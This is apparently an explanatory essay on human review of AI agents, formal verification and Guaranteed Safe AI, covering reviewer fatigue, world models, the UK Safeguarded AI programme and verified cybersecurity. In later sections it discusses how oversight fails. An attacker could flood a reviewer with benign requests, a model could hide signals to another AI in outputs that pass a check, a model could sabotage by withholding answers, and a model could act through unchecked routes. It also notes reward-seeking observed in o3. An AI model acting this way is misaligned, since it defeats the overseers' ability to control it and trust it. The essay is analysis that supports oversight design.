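Treating tests as a guarantee is risky. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent nearly twice as long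 on the tasks in which they fixed the defect. When a check failed visibly, they readily found the problem.

Reviewers may also become less careful over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code on GitHub. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. The AI-written code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the drop in comments suggests people were also looking less closely.

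Sending a reviewer too many requests can let more dangerous actions through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the reviewer saw all 125 proposed actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When a filter sent only the riskiest 64% to the reviewer, 42% got through. An attacker could therefore hide one harmful request among many harmless ones. The result follows from the simulation's assumptions about fatigue, and nobody has yet measured how quickly real reviewers tire in this setting.

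Real users sometimes give up on reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

### Keeping the human step useful

A high approval rate isn't enough to show that review has become a formality. If 1% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them and someone who never reads them approves 100%. There are better signs:

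- Reviewers ask fewer questions and make fewer comments as their approvals rise.
- They decide faster than anyone could read the request.
- They can't say what would have made them refuse.
- They approve requests that the builder knows to be bad.

The last sign is the most direct, and a builder can test for it by occasionally planting a forbidden request that can't take effect. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person examine long runs of approvals.

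The best way to protect reviewers' attention is to send them only the requests that the gate can't settle. Showing them the right information also helps. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's rules. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55% of the bad requests. With the original rule and a full log of events, they approved 32.5%. A third display used the same facts but stated the consequence directly, such as "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows". With this display, volunteers decided slightly faster but still approved 24% of the bad requests. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance.

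Showing people an agent's reasoning can lead them to accept a wrong answer. In small studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people often did this because the agent's steps looked reasonable. They recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of those steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a follow-up test, an improved version of the list helped people find errors faster than a standard log did. But it didn't clearly make their judgements more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before.

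There is even less reason to show people every step of a formal proof, because the kernel has already checked each one. Reviewers should spend their time on what the kernel can't check. Ammann's plan suggests showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing whether an agent's action can be undone.

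Edge cases are most useful when the reviewer has to answer a question about them. Before approving the email rule, for example, a reviewer could predict how the gate will handle an encrypted attachment, a public report that quotes one private figure, and a message to a contractor who has a company address. If a prediction is wrong, either the reviewer has misunderstood the rule or the rule doesn't match what people intended, and the loop should pause until they know which.

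## Judging whether capability and safety grow together

A more capable AI model can usually do more harm as well as more good. Supporters of propose-verify-decide loops hope to break this link, so that a better model brings more useful results without more failures.

Stated precisely, the claim is that if the checker is sound, the specification is right and neither changes, a stronger proposer will yield more useful results and no more violations. Let $A$ be the set of candidates that the loop accepts. As before, $S$ is the set that satisfies the specification, and $I$ is the set that people would accept if they fully understood them. Soundness means that $A\subseteq S$, and a right specification means that $S\subseteq I$, so

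$$A\subseteq S\subseteq I.$$

A stronger proposer can make $A$ larger, but it can't add anything outside $I$.

### The conditions behind the claim

The logic is simple, so the dispute is about whether its conditions hold in practice. For the accepted outputs to be safe:

- The checker must stay sound even when a stronger model looks for flaws in it.
- The specification must match what people want.
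- Any formal description of the world must match the real world closely enough.

People also care about the whole system, not just its accepted outputs. For the whole system to be safe:

- Everything the model does that could cause harm must pass through the checker.
- The people who run the loop must want something harmless.
- Training the model must not create dangers elsewhere.

The checker's soundness failed several times in 2026, and AI helped with both the attacks and the repairs. Kang and Kim report that an OpenAI agent turned one flaw in Lean's kernel into two distinct proofs of a false statement. AI also wrote con-leche, the verified kernel. The checker probably has the advantage in the long run, because a kernel is small and changes slowly, and each repair protects every later proof, while an attacker has to keep finding new flaws.

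Specifications are harder to protect, because a specification can seem right until the proposer improves. Suppose a power-grid specification limits the average load on each line but not the peak. A simple controller that keeps loads steady will never exploit the gap. A stronger one may learn to save money by overloading a line for one minute every hour. The specification was already wrong when the simple controller was in use, but that controller never reached the bad part of $S$.

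The loop also can't prevent harm from actions it doesn't check. Suppose an agent takes $N$ actions a day, a share $c$ of them pass through a perfect checker, and each of the others causes harm with probability $u$. The expected number of harmful actions is

$$N(1-c)u.$$

With 1,000 actions a day, 90% coverage and $u=1\%$, there is one harmful action a day. If a better model takes 10,000 actions a day with the same coverage and error rate, there will be ten, even though no checked action has failed. To keep the number at one, coverage has to rise to 99%, or the unchecked actions have to become ten times safer.

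### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious plan for meeting these conditions is Guaranteed Safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a family of approaches with three components. A world model predicts what an AI system's output would do, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides evidence that the output meets the specification according to the world model. The evidence must be quantitative, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.

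Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't support such guarantees for very capable systems. They compare AI to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives examples from each scale.

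| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws; 5: no model, because the guarantee covers every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | 1: human judges; 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written formal rules for limited properties; 5: AI-written parts that people have audited | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
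| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests; 2: standard tests | 4: automatic search for failures; 6: a search that would eventually cover every input | 8: a search with a known limit on what it has missed; 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure, including a full proof; 10: a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at Level 8 or above. A Lean proof reaches Level 9, but it can't make up for a poor world model. The learned walking simulators, in which robots almost never fell, were Level 1 world models, so even a flawless proof about the simulated robots would have been weak evidence about real ones. One system can use world models of different levels, such as rigorous models of its sensors and weaker models of the people around it.

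The plan gives an economic reason to expect capability and safety to grow together. Developers have to repeat a thorough set of tests for every new AI system, which tempts them to skip some of them. A world model, a specification and a verifier can serve many systems, so checking the next one may cost much less. But as the power-grid example shows, a specification that was good enough for one model may need more work before people use it with a stronger one.

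### Whether people can model the world well enough

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof applies to a system of symbols, while the most serious AI threats involve people, biology and other things nobody can describe completely. For example, engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but this proved nothing about the physical landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the failure risk. Perfect software would therefore have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

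The main reply, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, is that a world model can be a *sound overapproximation*. Such a model allows for everything that could really happen, and perhaps some things that couldn't, so it doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen.

Suppose a delivery robot has to avoid people on a pavement. Nobody can predict where each person will walk, but we can model each person as able to move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. If the robot needs one second and one metre to stop, it should brake whenever someone comes within 4 metres, so that it stops before anyone can reach it. The proof doesn't depend on predicting how people behave, but the robot may barely move in a crowd. The proof also fails if a cyclist approaches at 6 metres per second, so the robot has to watch for speeds above the limit and have a safe response ready.

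A guarantee can also allow for errors in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a proof covering $n$ steps should hold in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. At $\epsilon=1/10{,}000$, this bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. They suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. This helps if engineers use new observations to correct the model, but otherwise the same errors keep accumulating.

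DNA synthesis shows how much the difficulty of a safety check depends on the specification. Dickson argues that predicting a new virus's effects on people would require simulating a whole human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes the easier test of checking whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone, though the test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

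Even that test is far beyond current biology. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares proposals of this kind to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The test would also miss a harmful sequence that someone inserts directly into cells by gene editing, a danger Dickson mentions. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a much more realistic goal, a machine that provably refuses to make certain known pathogens.

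Steve Omohundro, one of their co-authors, answers Dickson differently. He argues that engineers don't need to verify every existing system, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. This works well when the aim is to protect the system itself. For example, a bank can build a payment server from simple parts and prove that no message makes it reveal a key. The approach works less well when the aim is to show that a system won't harm anything else. To prove that an agent's ordinary-looking web requests never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server, people would need a formal model of that server too.

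Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that a machine matches the one described in a proof. Cryptographic records and tamper-evident hardware can help, but someone still has to trust the manufacturer or inspect the hardware. Ammann treats this as an open problem.

The two sides partly agree. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and recommends it for power grids, supply chains and other areas that science already describes well. Dickson accepts that formal methods can make software and vehicles safer.

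They mainly disagree about how soon AI will help with modelling. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but expected major help with modelling only from superintelligent AI, if it came at all. AI has progressed much faster at proofs than Dickson expected it to at modelling. Tegmark reports that AI's success at proving that existing code meets its specification rose from 68% to 96% in a year, and the long mathematical proofs of 2026 went much further. The evidence of progress is much weaker for models and specifications, which Dickson's objection was about.

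Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. Written assumptions are easier to challenge but can still be false, and the word "guaranteed" may lead people to trust them more than they should.

### How the UK programme changed course

The UK's Safeguarded AI programme set out in 2024 to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a *gatekeeper* that verifies what the AI does. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, gives the programme's budget as £59 million.

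The programme originally planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that ARIA cancelled that plan because general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary skills. Dalrymple later became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

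By May 2026, the programme had redirected the £18 million intended for fine-tuning models towards tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme therefore turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

The cancelled fine-tuning work is evidence for one part of the claim that capability and safety grow together, since general progress in AI had made better proposers available without a special effort. The loss of confidence in an agreement on gatekeepers is evidence against another part, because a sound checker can't make powerful AI safe if developers deploy the AI without it. Neither change shows that the technical plan for gatekeepers would have failed.

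Cybersecurity is a more practical starting point than biology or human behaviour because people wrote the software and can rewrite it. In May 2026, Ammann opened a £20 million call for three to six "blue teams" to build verified security software and one independent "red team" to attack it. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks for building and proving, one for attacks, and one for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The first projects were due to start in September 2026.

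### The same loop in an attacker's hands

If a loop checks whether an attack works, a stronger proposer finds more working attacks, and a sound checker makes them more reliable. The AI agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident ran this kind of loop. Capability and safety still grow together in such a case, but only with safety defined by the attacker's specification, which describes the harm that everyone else wants to prevent.

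AI has already made security flaws easier to find. Ammann reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Such searches can help defenders fix flaws and attackers exploit them, but attackers have an advantage because they need only one flaw.

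Ammann argues that defenders could gain an advantage over attackers. An attack over a network works by sending data that makes software do something its designers didn't intend. If a proof shows that no data can do this, the attacker has no such flaw to find, however capable their AI is. Better tools for finding bugs, by contrast, help attackers as well as defenders.

Some practical evidence for this comes from HACMS, a US military research programme that put formally verified components, including the seL4 kernel, into real vehicles. The components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even in a helicopter with people on board.

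However, the argument excludes phishing, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and attacks on the physical hardware. Ammann estimates that 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from the kind that verification could prevent, so the other 60–70% would remain even if every program were perfect. Attackers might also switch to attacks that verification can't prevent. A proof about source code doesn't cover the compiler or the processor, so attackers can still look for flaws there.

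A failed proof may reveal a bug, and an attacker can use that information until the defender installs a fix. Power and water companies often can't replace old software or shut it down for long, so the programme favours components that operators can add to existing systems, such as a verified gateway between a control system and the internet. Stronger models will make cyberspace safer only if defenders install verified software faster than attackers find flaws in the software it replaces.

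### What a check leaves unknown about the model

A passed check doesn't show that the model has good goals or will behave well elsewhere. This is intentional in Guaranteed Safe AI, because the guarantee is supposed to hold even if nobody understands the model. According to Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, part of a survey of AI safety research, the approach doesn't require a way to extract what a model knows. It does require people to match formal concepts to things in the world.

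A harmful model might still hide information in an output that passes the check. If $M$ outputs are acceptable, the model's choice among them can carry up to $\log_2 M$ bits. With 1,024 acceptable delivery schedules, that is 10 bits, which could be enough to send a prearranged signal to another AI system. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests also requiring a proof that only one answer is correct. The model can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

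This could work for a question such as "what is the largest number in this list?" It is much less practical for software, because there are a huge number of ways to write the same correct program. A model could also send one bit with each of a thousand answers. A model with harmful goals could sabotage a project just by declining to help, since a sound checker can't tell whether the model was unable to find an answer or withheld it.

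The model may also affect the world without going through the checker. Kang and Kim point out that a monitor can contain a program only if every route out passes through it. People can list and check the routes when there are few, but when the routes can't be listed, testing some of them doesn't prove there are no others. Ammann accepts that the gains from these loops still depend partly on how aligned and reliable the models are.

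Another concern is that skills from checkable tasks will carry over to uncheckable ones. Dalrymple told ARIA that the programme's open-source tools would give leading AI companies new tasks for training their models in formal reasoning. Dalrymple called this a win for both sides, because a proof is harder to fake than a passed test and better models would make the tools more useful. But a model that learns to write long proofs may also get better at planning cyberattacks or fraud, where no checker limits what it does.

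Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting this risk with a specialised prover, trained only on mathematics and computer science, whose only actions would be to add proved facts to a library. AlphaProof was fairly close to this design. But general-purpose models, which contain a great deal of information about the outside world, did much of the most impressive work of 2026, including the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A builder who wants the strongest proposer may therefore not choose a specialised prover.

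It is unclear how much training on checked proofs improves a model's other skills. In the experiment on OpenAI's o3, later versions were more likely to seek reward, which suggests that training can change more than the skills it targets. That experiment didn't involve formal proofs, though. Researchers could test the question directly by training one copy of a model on checked proofs and another on ordinary text, using the same amount of computing, and then comparing them on finding security flaws, planning and persuasion. If the copy trained on proofs did better, the training would have added capability in areas where the loop adds no safety.

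AI companies would probably train models to reason better even without these tools, so releasing the tools may add little risk. The benefit of verified software may also outweigh the harm from slightly better models. But neither point makes the models themselves safe. *Proofs, Not Prayers*, which argues for formal oversight of AI, acknowledges that such oversight can help only with things that people can prove or disprove. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety, and thinks a plan to build it instead of general AI would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend combining their approach with testing and research on how models work inside.

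### Measuring joint growth

Builders can test the claim on their own systems by tracking a few numbers each time they upgrade the model.

*Coverage* is the share of deployed actions that fall under a checked specification. It should give more weight to actions that could do more harm, since checking a thousand routine emails doesn't make up for one unchecked bank transfer. It should also count only checks of the property that matters. For example, in OpenAI's October 2026 catalogue, about 45% of the manuscripts had some Lean code, but at most about 35% had code for their main result.

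Measuring *violations per accepted output* requires checking outputs against what people wanted as well as against the specification. The comparison of KaPilot's specifications with expert versions did this, but Soteria's count of zero violations relied only on the written rules.

This measurement takes more work as the loop produces more outputs. If a better model produces ten times as many outputs, the violation rate has to fall to a tenth of its old level to keep the total number of violations from rising. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low takes a sample ten times as large with no violations in it.

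The *proof effort per line of code* shows whether verification is keeping up with the software that AI writes. Ammann puts the work on seL4 at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines, or 2.9 person-years per thousand lines, though other estimates are nearer 2. If three people verified 1,000 lines in one of the programme's six-week building periods, the work would take about 0.35 person-years, roughly an eighth of Ammann's figure, and use up to about £200,000 of computing.

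A low cost per line can be misleading if the proof covers only an easy property or the code is longer than necessary. A fair comparison would use the same program and specification, and include the cost of writing and reviewing the specification and of repairing the proof after updates. Cost also doesn't show whether the proof covers the right risks.

The programme's attack cycles could test the claim more directly. More ambitious verified systems would support it if the number of successful attacks stayed low, though one week without a successful attack is weak evidence. Whenever a much stronger model becomes available, the red team could also use it to attack systems from earlier cycles, with the software and specification unchanged. A successful attack would reveal a gap that the weaker model had missed, and the red team's report could show whether the gap was in the checker, the specification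 or the assumptions about the hardware.
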